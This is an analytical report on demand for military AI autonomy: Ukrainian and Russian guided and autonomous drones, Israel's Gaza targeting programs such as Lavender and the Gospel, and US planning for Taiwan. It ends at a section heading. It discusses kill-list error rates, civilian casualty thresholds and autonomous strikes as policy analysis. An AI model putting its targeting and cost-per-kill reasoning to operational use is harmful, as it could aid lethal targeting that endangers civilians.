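The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares many of these systems to autofocus on a camera. The startup is The Fourth Law, whose TFL-1 module uses neural networks to identify Russian targets as well as follow them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs it, calls guidance over the last stretch of a flight the first of five steps toward drones that can fly whole missions without a pilot.

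A person has chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the radio link is lost. TFL-1 guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025). At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Those seconds hardly matter when the target is a tank in an empty field, but in a town someone could walk up to the target vehicle in that time.

Terminal guidance does not help if jamming stops the drone before the pilot has seen a target. The software may also lose the target behind trees or smoke, or begin to follow something similar nearby. Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) that bad weather and fast or camouflaged targets also caused problems. She writes that recognition software spots some decoys that fool people, but needs a constant supply of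 new battlefield images because the enemy keeps changing its methods.

### What Ukraine buys

Ukraine spends mostly on drones and only a little on guidance. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*, reported contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion (roughly $7.5 billion) for the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. FPVs made up the largest share. By comparison, KSE estimates that all the drones Ukraine produced in 2025 were worth $6.3 billion.

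Orders for drones with AI guidance are much smaller. In 2024, according to Bondar, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

The next year Auterion, a software company with offices in Virginia and Munich, agreed to send 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a Financial Times report, says this was ten times the scale of the company's earlier deliveries. The kits can track a moving target from up to a kilometre away. They work out at about $1,500 each, including a camera and a radio that a drone would need anyway, so the guidance itself costs less.

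Deliveries of 50,000 Shrike FPVs with Auterion's software preinstalled began in July 2026. Germany is paying for them, according to a defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*.

The two Auterion orders cover 83,000 drones. If Ukraine uses 200,000 drones a month, which is a low estimate, 83,000 would last less than two weeks and make up about 3.5 percent of a year's use.

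The true share is higher because Ukrainian companies also sell guidance, but nobody has published a total. Vyriy, a large drone manufacturer, announced that it was starting mass production of its standard FPV with the TFL-1 module, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Around then, in September 2025, Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports. The public orders do not show that this happened.

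In 2026 the ministry began to guarantee some units a monthly supply of the drones most in demand. Its list divides FPVs into radio-controlled and fibre-optic models and does not mention guidance. This suggests that the ministry treats fibre-optic cable as a standard answer to jamming and guidance software as an extra, but the evidence is weak because a radio-controlled drone can carry a guidance module.

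Low demand is only one possible reason for the small numbers. Azhnyuk told razomua.media (*FPV at the price of a smartphone*) that the state took much longer to approve his company's autonomous drone than it takes to approve an ordinary FPV, because the rules are stricter. Some soldiers also doubted the technology at first, and one unit ordered its first batch of TFL-1 modules only after a demonstration.

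Foreign governments paid for both Auterion orders, so the orders reflect what allies were willing to give as well as what Ukraine wanted. Ukraine's own procurement is a better guide to its demand. Since March 2026 the ministry has ranked drones using combat data, and the General Staff has used the ranking, along with requests from units, to decide what to buy. If guided drones do better in combat, they should rise in the ranking and the ministry will buy more of them, even if nobody asks for autonomy.

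Investors have been keener on the software than buyers have. KSE estimates that Ukrainian defence companies raised about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software. But investors favoured software partly because it carried less risk than making weapons and faced fewer export restrictions, so their investments are weak evidence of what soldiers need.

### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

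The usual argument for guidance is that it raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures come from Bondar's March 2025 study, which is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees know a great deal about how drones perform, but some of them sell the software, and interviews are weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits.

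The figures are also rough. Bondar describes a three- or fourfold gain, which fits a rise from 20 to 70 or 80 percent, but a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. She adds that a unit may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies a hit rate of about 12 percent before guidance and at least 50 percent after it. Her standard for success is fairly loose, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point.

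If terminal guidance alone produced this gain, most drones must previously have failed in the last stretch. A drone's overall hit rate is its chance of getting close to the target multiplied by its chance of hitting from there, and terminal guidance improves only the second. An overall rate of 75 percent therefore requires at least 75 percent of drones to get close. If the same drones hit only 15 percent of the time without guidance, at most a fifth of those that got close hit their targets.

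That is plausible where jammers protect the target or where the signal fades as the drone descends, but much less likely where jamming covers the whole route. Bondar's figure, however, is for autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance over the last stretch but can also help a drone earlier in its flight. Terminal guidance alone should therefore bring a smaller gain.

The newer figures are not much more reliable. In tests of TFL-1, the first ten launches all hit their targets, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Le Monde. A system with a 75 percent hit rate would hit ten out of ten only about once in 18 tries, so either the module was better than Bondar's figures suggest, or the tests were easier than ordinary combat. According to the title of the razomua.media article, the company's new Lupynis-10 drone hits four times more accurately. Applied to a 15 percent hit rate, that would give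 60 percent, but the baseline is unclear and this kind of claim helps to sell drones. The Ministry of Defence's combat records could probably settle the matter, but the ministry has not published hit rates for guided and unguided drones.

### What a hit costs

Suppose an FPV costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time under jamming, the middle of Bondar's lower range. Each hit then costs about $3,333, the drone's price divided by its hit rate. Suppose also that guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, whether it comes from TFL-1, which reportedly costs about $50, or from the kits in the Pentagon contract, which cost about $1,500 each.

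There is no good public figure for how often a piloted drone hits when its link is not jammed, so we assume it hits half the time, while the guided drone still hits 75 percent of the time.

| | Piloted drone, $500 | With a $50 module | With a $1,500 kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, jammed link | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| Cost per hit, jammed link | $3,333 | $733 | $2,667 |
| Hit rate, clear link | 50% | 75% | 75% |
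| Cost per hit, clear link | $1,000 | $733 | $2,667 |

The cheap module saves $2,600 per hit under jamming and $267 with a clear link, so about nine-tenths of the larger saving depends on jamming. The expensive kit saves $667 per hit under jamming but more than doubles the cost of each hit when the link is clear.

The software pays for itself if the piloted drone's hit rate is below a certain threshold. That threshold is the guided hit rate times the price of the drone, divided by the combined price of the drone and software. It is 68 percent for the $50 module, so the module would be worth buying in almost any war, and 19 percent for the $1,500 kit. If the piloted drone hits 20 percent of the time and the guided one 70 percent, which are also within Bondar's ranges, the kit raises the cost per hit even under jamming.

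The result changes for a $3,000 drone, where the kit breaks even if the piloted version hits half the time, the rate assumed here for a clear link. An army fighting insurgents could therefore have a financial reason to buy terminal guidance for its more expensive drones, even if nobody jammed them. Hills and buildings would give it another reason, because they block radio signals in any war.

The calculation also leaves out the crew's time. If four people spend an hour on each flight, a hit under jamming takes about 27 person-hours without guidance and 5 with it. With a clear link, it takes 8 and 5. A country short of soldiers may value saving those hours more than saving drones.

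### Too few crews

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and the officials Bondar interviewed said their main aim was to remove people from direct combat. Serhii Honcharov, executive director of the Ukrainian industry association NAUDI, said in the РБК-Україна news article *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026) that the armed forces were rushing to adopt robotic systems to move people back from the line of contact.

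Remote control can do much of this. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of armed ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Bondar notes that people steered all the machines remotely. KSE found that 61 percent of the value of Ukraine's ground-robot output in 2025 came from vehicles for jobs such as carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

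Terminal guidance mainly eases a shortage of skilled pilots. Soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, according to Bondar, whereas learning to fly an FPV by hand takes far longer. But a guided strike still needs most of the crew. A drone that searched for its own target would need fewer people, so the shortage creates some demand for autonomous weapons even where the radio link works. The same shortage could arise in a counterinsurgency, but an army usually needs fewer strikes in that kind of war.

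*Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes the Bumblebee, an American drone that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses. Its software picks out a particular target from a stored set, locks on and guides the drone to it. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. Working without a pilot could mean only that the drone finishes the attack alone, or that no person chose the target.

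### Interceptors against massed raids

Ukraine's need to stop large raids also creates demand for automation. In October 2025, it faced about 170 Shahed-type drones a day and could not afford to fire an expensive missile at each one. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how it turned to mobile gun teams, sensors that detect drones by sound, and cheap interceptor drones that destroy other drones in flight.

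KSE dates the start of active interceptor development to 2025. Euromaidan Press reported that year that manufacturers had made only individual units and, according to Zelenskyy, lacked money to make more. By 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall had carried out thousands of interceptions, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*. Only dozens of these, a few percent at most, had used AI since November. SkyFall trained the AI system for its P1-Sun Long interceptor on more than 10,000 recordings of real interceptions. In a demonstration against a replica Shahed, an operator still controlled the first part of the flight.

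Merops, another interceptor, also still requires human operators. LB.ua (2026) reported in September on instructors training crews to use it.

Interception is one of the easiest uses of autonomous targeting to justify. Nobody is aboard a Shahed, and it is easier to recognise in the sky than a combatant in a village. A mistake would usually just waste an interceptor, though it could also hit a friendly aircraft or drop debris on people below. The automatic mode of the US Navy's Phalanx gun has a similar justification. Demand for autonomous interceptors comes from the number of incoming drones and the few minutes available to stop them, so it would exist even without jamming.

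Autonomy on one side can also create demand for it on the other. Jammers cannot bring down a drone that needs no signal, so defenders have to hit it physically. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that this has already shifted Ukrainian air defence from jamming back toward interception.

### Delta

Software that organises the fighting is much more widely used than drones that choose targets. Delta, the main Ukrainian system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Bondar and Mande explain that it grew one application at a time. It now combines drone video with satellite images, acoustic sensors, intelligence from allies and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It also helps units keep their drones from colliding and tell friendly forces from enemy ones.

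Ukraine needs such software partly because it flies around 400 types of drone. Delta's AI supports officers' decisions by analysing video and pointing out possible targets, but the officers still decide what to attack. Delta's development resembles Project Maven's, except that soldiers at the front shaped Delta from the start.

Foreign companies also supply decision-support software. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian military uses software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Commanders had sometimes waited hours or days for information from separate systems, and the software let them get it sooner.

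Russia wants similar tools. It is building a system called Svod, and its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed. Russian military theorists have named Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage, so one army's software created demand for similar software in the other. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder that the side whose system had more data and interpreted it better would gain the advantage (*Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026).

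Jamming creates less demand for autonomy in battle-management systems than in guided drones, because battle-management systems depend on communications. Kostiuk and colleagues find that Ukraine's rely heavily on commercial satellites. The demand comes instead from the amount of information and the speed of the fighting, which is also why analysts in the American campaign against Islamic State wanted help.

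### Targets that no person chose

Bondar and Mande judge the V2U to be the Russian drone closest to full autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. Russia has kept changing the design. There is no public count of attacks in which a V2U chose its own target, and most of the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian examination of wreckage.

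A strike by a different Russian drone, the Molniya, left much better evidence. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think it had no pilot because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone was also flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

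Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. It held images of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course, and code that listed the kinds of object the software could recognise and attack. The investigators believe an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to choose a propane tank as its target.

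According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and blew up. Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was in control at the end. The account of how the drone chose its target is less certain, because it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters saw Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were from photographs. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

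Even if the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software selected only which part of it to hit. The drone was an autonomous weapon if the tank counts as the target. If the station does, the attack resembles one by a cruise missile that compares its camera view with a stored picture. In either case, a person had decided to attack a place where civilians fill their cars, so better recognition software would not have made the attack much safer for them.

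Russia had reasons beyond jamming to remove the pilot. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that ordinary detectors, many of which rely on radio signals, might not give early warning of such drones. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, and one operator can prepare several without flying any. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing the system over the city since May.

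The clearest case of a machine choosing people to attack comes from Ukraine. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a drone manufacturer confirmed that, about two years earlier, it had sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met. Two Russian soldiers died. If the manufacturer's account is accurate, no human chose either man as a target.

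That was a single test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. It shows that the manufacturer wanted to try the technology, but not that the army wanted to buy it. The instruction to "destroy everything" can make sense only where commanders believe that everyone in the area is a legitimate target. They can sometimes believe this about a stretch of front, but an army fighting insurgents in a town can almost never give such an order.

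Ukraine is now testing AI systems that select targets in Russian-held Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August. Crimea lies well behind the front, where a link to a drone is difficult to maintain and a fibre-optic cable may not reach. The tests fit the expectation that demand for autonomous weapons grows with the distance they must fly without contact.

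### Autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, both armies routinely used terminal guidance. Most combat systems still left the decision to fire to a person, Ukraine's council of weapons manufacturers told РБК-Україна. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

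Zelenskyy expects a change sooner. On 23 September, as Russian drones struck Kyiv, he told the UN General Assembly there was a real possibility that AI, and no longer only humans, would begin making battlefield decisions the following year. He said the war should end before that happened (Bellini, 2026, *Zelenskyy urges world leaders to cut off Russia's money and war machine*; РБК-Україна, 2026, *Зеленський*). Kakissis (2026) also reported the warning at the end of October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

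The warning was also part of an appeal for pressure on Russia, so Zelenskyy had a reason to make the danger sound close. Its meaning is unclear. If "deciding" includes Delta's software proposing which target to attack next, AI has been influencing decisions for some time. If it means drones choosing whom to kill, they already did so in the Bakhmut test and possibly in the Zaporizhzhia strike, and 2027 might only bring more such attacks.

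Earlier forecasts have been too optimistic, including Azhnyuk's about guidance on most frontline drones. But autonomous weapons may spread faster than guidance modules did, because much of the hardware is already at the front. A drone that can recognise a tank and fly into it needs little extra equipment to attack without a pilot marking the target first.

Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the Ukrainian AI company Winstars.AI, expects the first big change to be in speed. He told РБК-Україна that people often have to pass on and assess information in several steps between detecting a target and acting on it, and that software could make this several times faster. If he is right, human approval will become one of the slowest parts of an attack, and commanders will have a reason to drop it even when the radio works.

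## Gaza: software that proposes targets

Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent only seconds approving some of the attacks that software had proposed, even though their radio links worked. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and took about 240 captive. Israel responded with a far larger bombing campaign than any of its previous ones in Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that the militants had no real air defences, so aircraft could watch the territory almost constantly, and that Israel also had decades of stored surveillance data. An army in that position has little use for a weapon that can finish its attack alone. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) needed more targets, because they kept running out.

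### What the four programs do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) confirms using it and says that the program combines data from separate databases to suggest physical objects that may be connected to an armed group. The IDF says an analyst must then examine the suggestion independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the result. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that the suggestions included private homes of suspected militants, so the program could also be used to kill particular people.

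The IDF has changed how it describes the Gospel. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson advertised a tool that could "produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Since 2024 the IDF has denied that the software can generate targets on its own. Both descriptions can be true if a suggestion becomes a target only when an officer approves it, but the IDF stopped advertising the tool's speed once it became controversial.

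Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 and Local Call published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. They said that the Lavender program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that an analyst may not rely on it alone to identify someone as a target. In its reply to the Guardian, quoted in Meyer's *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (2024), it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

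That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a program based on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program records of people the military already suspects and unclassified records of everyone else. The program finds the features that distinguish the suspects and scores other people by their resemblance to them. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, suggested features such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a possible target.

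Where's Daddy follows the phones of people already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Abraham's sources named it as one of several tracking programs. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The IDF's statement does not mention Where's Daddy. The obvious weakness is that a phone may no longer be with its owner. Human Rights Watch adds that locating phones from cell towers is imprecise, and that power cuts and network damage made it less precise in Gaza.

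Fire Factory plans raids after people have approved the targets. It calculates how much ordnance a raid needs, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). This account came from IDF officials, who said that people vet each target and raid plan (The Japan Times, 2023). Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* connected the tools to preparations for a strike on Iran, so at least some of the demand for this planning software came from the prospect of war with a state. Its role in the Gaza campaign is unclear. The IDF's statement does not mention it, and RUSI considered it unknown whether machine learning helped to plan strikes there.

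### Running out of targets

In June 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 campaign, he said, a new targets division that relied on AI had produced 100 a day. The interview took place more than three months before the Hamas attack (The Jewish Press, 2024), so he was not defending the war that followed.

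+972 Magazine compiled the number of targets Israel struck in each major campaign in Gaza. Dividing each number by the length of the campaign gives the average number struck per day.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

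Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year cannot cover everything the IDF found, because at that rate it would have needed more than a century to find the targets it struck in 2014. He must have been comparing a quiet year with a day of war, or counting only some kinds of target. But the shortage of targets is well supported. Intelligence officers told +972 that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of bombing in 2014, and again after ten days in 2021.

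The software did not solve the problem at once. The IDF says it first used the Gospel in the 2021 campaign, when the second shortage occurred, and the pace of attack in that campaign was lower than in 2012. In 2023 a senior officer in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post that AI allowed the military, for the first time, to find targets faster than it attacked them.

The IDF struck 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, more than 500 a day, and over 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the Gospel quickly refilled the target bank, which let the bombing continue without a break. The NZ Herald's reprint of the Post investigation describes the software as the product of a decade of work.

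Senior officers had wanted such software well before the war. The IDF created the targets division in 2019, according to +972, and Human Rights Watch found a 2020 article on the military's own website about a tool much like the Gospel. In his book, Sariel, the commander of the main intelligence unit, called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and argued that no number of staff could produce enough targets per day during a war. A shortage of known targets was therefore a stated motive in Israel's case, since both he and the chief of staff had described it publicly and presented AI as the answer.

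### A wider definition of a target

The IDF also ended the shortage by changing who and what it would bomb. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars it attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each man, find his house and confirm that he was in it, which was manageable for a few dozen men. After 7 October the IDF decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

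By this account, the policy came first and created the need for Lavender. The definition then loosened when names ran short. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that his unit attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that his superiors "really shouted" for more. Another officer said he had once added about 1,200 names to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

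Something similar happened with buildings. In the first five days, 1,329 of the targets, almost half, were what the IDF calls power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 that planners looked for a floor or office with some connection to Hamas, and that the army destroyed whole buildings to put pressure on civilians. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Either way, an army will take much longer to run out of targets if it counts a tower block as a target because of one office.

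RUSI concludes that the IDF used AI more to expand and speed up its targeting than to refine it. The IDF, however, told The Washington Post, in remarks carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Better intelligence can do that, since an analyst who sees all the reports on a building is less likely to mistake a clinic for a command post. But the evidence on motive supports RUSI's conclusion, because Kochavi and Sariel both recommended the software for the number of targets it could produce.

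Three of Abraham's sources said that the air force killed junior suspects with unguided bombs to save precision weapons for more important targets. So the IDF relied on software to choose these men and find them at home, but needed no autonomy in the bombs it dropped on them.

One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Others cited American pressure. The tracking programs also became less useful as Israel destroyed homes and displaced almost the whole population. Software had ended the shortage of names, so strikes were now limited by the supply of bombs and usable addresses.

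### Ten percent of 37,000

Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. According to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and judged that 90 percent had some affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence for each person. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, listening to confirm that the voice was a man's, because the military wings had no women.

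The IDF denied that any such kill list existed and said its rules require an analyst to examine every case independently. Meyer pointed out that none of the sources was named and that Fortune, the magazine he wrote for, could not verify their accounts. First-hand accounts from six officers are stronger evidence than an account from one, but all six spoke to the same journalist. Each may also have seen only part of the process, which would explain why they disagree about how long the practice lasted.

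A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names gives an estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked, but the number the IDF killed by mistake could be well above or below that. Some of those wrongly marked may never have been attacked, and some strikes may have targeted a correctly marked man who was not there. B. said that the most common error was bombing whoever had been given the target's phone, such as a son or brother, along with the rest of the household.

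The figure of 3,700 is rough even as a count of wrong names. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the error rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 names. The sample also covered only one version of the list. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the share of errors would normally rise as the list grew toward its peak of 37,000.

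There is another reason to suspect that the error rate was higher at the peak. +972 reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the program had found 33,300, more than the estimated membership of Hamas. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, so the total is possible, but Lavender would have had to find every Hamas member and at least 3,300 from the smaller group. The list more likely included people outside the military wings. B. said that at lower thresholds it included police officers and civil defence workers, and another source said that engineers had used civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives when training the program.

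Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 errors would mean that Lavender wrongly marked roughly one non-member in every 600. A program can be right about nearly every civilian and still list thousands of them, because civilians far outnumber fighters.

Nobody outside the IDF can check any of this, because only the military has the list, the sample and the rule its staff used to decide who counted as affiliated. The training method makes checking harder because the program learns from suspects and from people nobody has classified, which leaves no confirmed group of civilians on which to measure false alarms. Checking strikes afterwards would help, but RUSI notes that Abraham's sources said the army had stopped assessing the results of attacks on junior militants. If so, the IDF may not know the true error rate either. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used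 the tools, so researchers cannot trace a strike back to the software.

### Whether this was counterinsurgency

Hamas's fighters lived among civilians and often could not be recognized by sight, as in any counterinsurgency. In other ways the war was much closer to a conventional one. Hamas governed the territory, organized its men into brigades and battalions, and had special forces, anti-tank teams and a large tunnel network. The IDF says Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters. In the first five weeks, the IDF attacked more targets per day than the roughly 340 that American forces averaged against Iran in 2026, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

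Both parts of this mixture created demand for software. The scale of the campaign made commanders want hundreds of targets a day, which a counterinsurgency rarely needs, and the nature of the enemy made its members hard to identify. The IDF's procedures allow attacks on members of an organized armed group for their membership alone, much as an army may attack enemy soldiers whatever they are doing. In Gaza the IDF wanted a program like Lavender because it was trying to work out membership from data. The Gospel looks for useful buildings, which is more like what Project Maven's software did in American campaigns.

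Gaza also differs from the earlier counterinsurgency cases in how much risk to civilians commanders accepted. The RAF would not fire a self-guided Brimstone in Afghanistan partly because it might hit a bus. General Peter Gersten, who helped to run the American air campaign against Islamic State, said that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero. Abraham's sources said that the IDF accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses every strike individually.

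If the sources are right, the presence of civilians does not by itself limit the demand for automation. It did in Afghanistan because British rules gave great weight to bystanders. An army that accepts more civilian deaths needs less certainty about each target, so it can use less reliable software.

### American computing

Tracking a whole population takes a great deal of storage and processing, and Israel bought much of it from American companies. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) reported that the military's use of commercial AI and computing services rose sharply during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon. It called this a leading example of armed forces using commercial American models in active warfare, although the companies had not originally developed them to help decide whom to kill.

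Noon Post names Google and Amazon, which supplied cloud services under a contract called Project Nimbus, and Microsoft, which it says hosted large amounts of Unit 8200's data. It also cites documents leaked in 2025 and 2026 showing that Microsoft provided a cloud environment cut off from the public internet. The article is openly hostile to Israel and gives little detail, so these claims need better support, but they broadly fit the Associated Press findings.

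Israeli forces have also scanned the faces of Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza since November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (AI-DSS stands for AI decision-support systems). Whistleblowers said the scans had wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants, leading to their arrest. It is unknown whether the results feed into Lavender. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, considers it possible but stresses that the reporting is limited and hard to verify.

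Zeteo's *Big Tech Is Powering Israel's AI War Machine*, summarizing a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that Israel has invested heavily in putting AI into weapons as well as intelligence. That demand is broader than anything visible in the bombing of Gaza, and it comes from a country that has also fought Iran. The cloud purchases are weaker evidence about weapons, because a military that stores millions of calls and images needs computers for them whether or not it wants drones that attack by themselves.

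### What a few seconds of approval can do

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons but does not count the Israeli programs among them, because a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan go further and regard the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. The IDF's written procedures support this view. They require an analyst to identify the target, an authorized officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike after considering legal advice, precautions and the expected harm to civilians.

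Critics accept that people were present but question how much they contributed. B. said that he contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". The Lieber Institute article argues that such a check can never satisfy the legal duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, even if officers relied on it only occasionally.

Twenty seconds may be plenty for an officer looking at a picture of a rocket launcher, but it is far too little to learn whether a man belongs to Hamas, and B. was not trying to find that out. Checking for a man's voice would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male police officer, a militant's brother or a man who shared a militant's nickname. These were among the people Lavender was most likely to confuse with militants.

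Adding more officials does not necessarily help. The IDF emphasizes that the people who identify a target are not those who decide to strike it. That separation is a safeguard if each of them examines the evidence independently. If the commander relies on the analyst and the analyst relies on the score, both may approve the attack when only the program has assessed whether the man was a fighter.

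Some officers defended the practice. One said the army had no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, so it had to accept the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program might make fewer mistakes than tired and angry people. But under the earlier policy the IDF would not have bombed most of these men at home, so Lavender's errors added to the human ones instead of replacing them.

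The army could also have made a real check of some kind if it had been willing to bomb fewer people each day. At 20 seconds a name, 100 officers could get through 37,000 names in about two hours. At an hour a name, the same officers working ten hours a day would need 37 days, and the targets division alone had hundreds of staff. A full investigation of every man would probably have taken much longer than an hour each.

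The label matters less in law than the dispute suggests, because the same duties apply whether a list comes from an informer, a spreadsheet or a neural network. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, take all feasible precautions, and treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that attacks would violate the laws of war, and could be war crimes, if they relied on the programs' recommendations without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians. Andersin concludes that commanders need to understand how the software works and take enough time to verify what it proposes.

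The label does matter for rules that apply only to autonomous weapons, because under the American test these strikes fall outside them. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender was a decision-support system in name only when the army used it against junior suspects in the first weeks. There is less evidence that this was true of the Gospel, although a former intelligence officer told +972 that the person checking its targets "need not spend a lot of time on them". Removing that person would have saved the IDF a few seconds per target, but the IDF would have lost its main answer to the charge that machines were choosing whom to kill.

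## The United States and China: buying for a war not yet fought

Israel turned to targeting software after running out of targets in earlier campaigns. The United States has never fought China over Taiwan, so its demand for autonomy there rests on forecasts of how well Chinese jammers would work, how many American ships would sink and whether China would attack. Nobody can check these forecasts against combat records, as Ukraine's defence ministry can check the performance of its drones. Even so, they have helped to justify the largest request for uncrewed systems the Pentagon has made.

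### Why planners want machines for Taiwan

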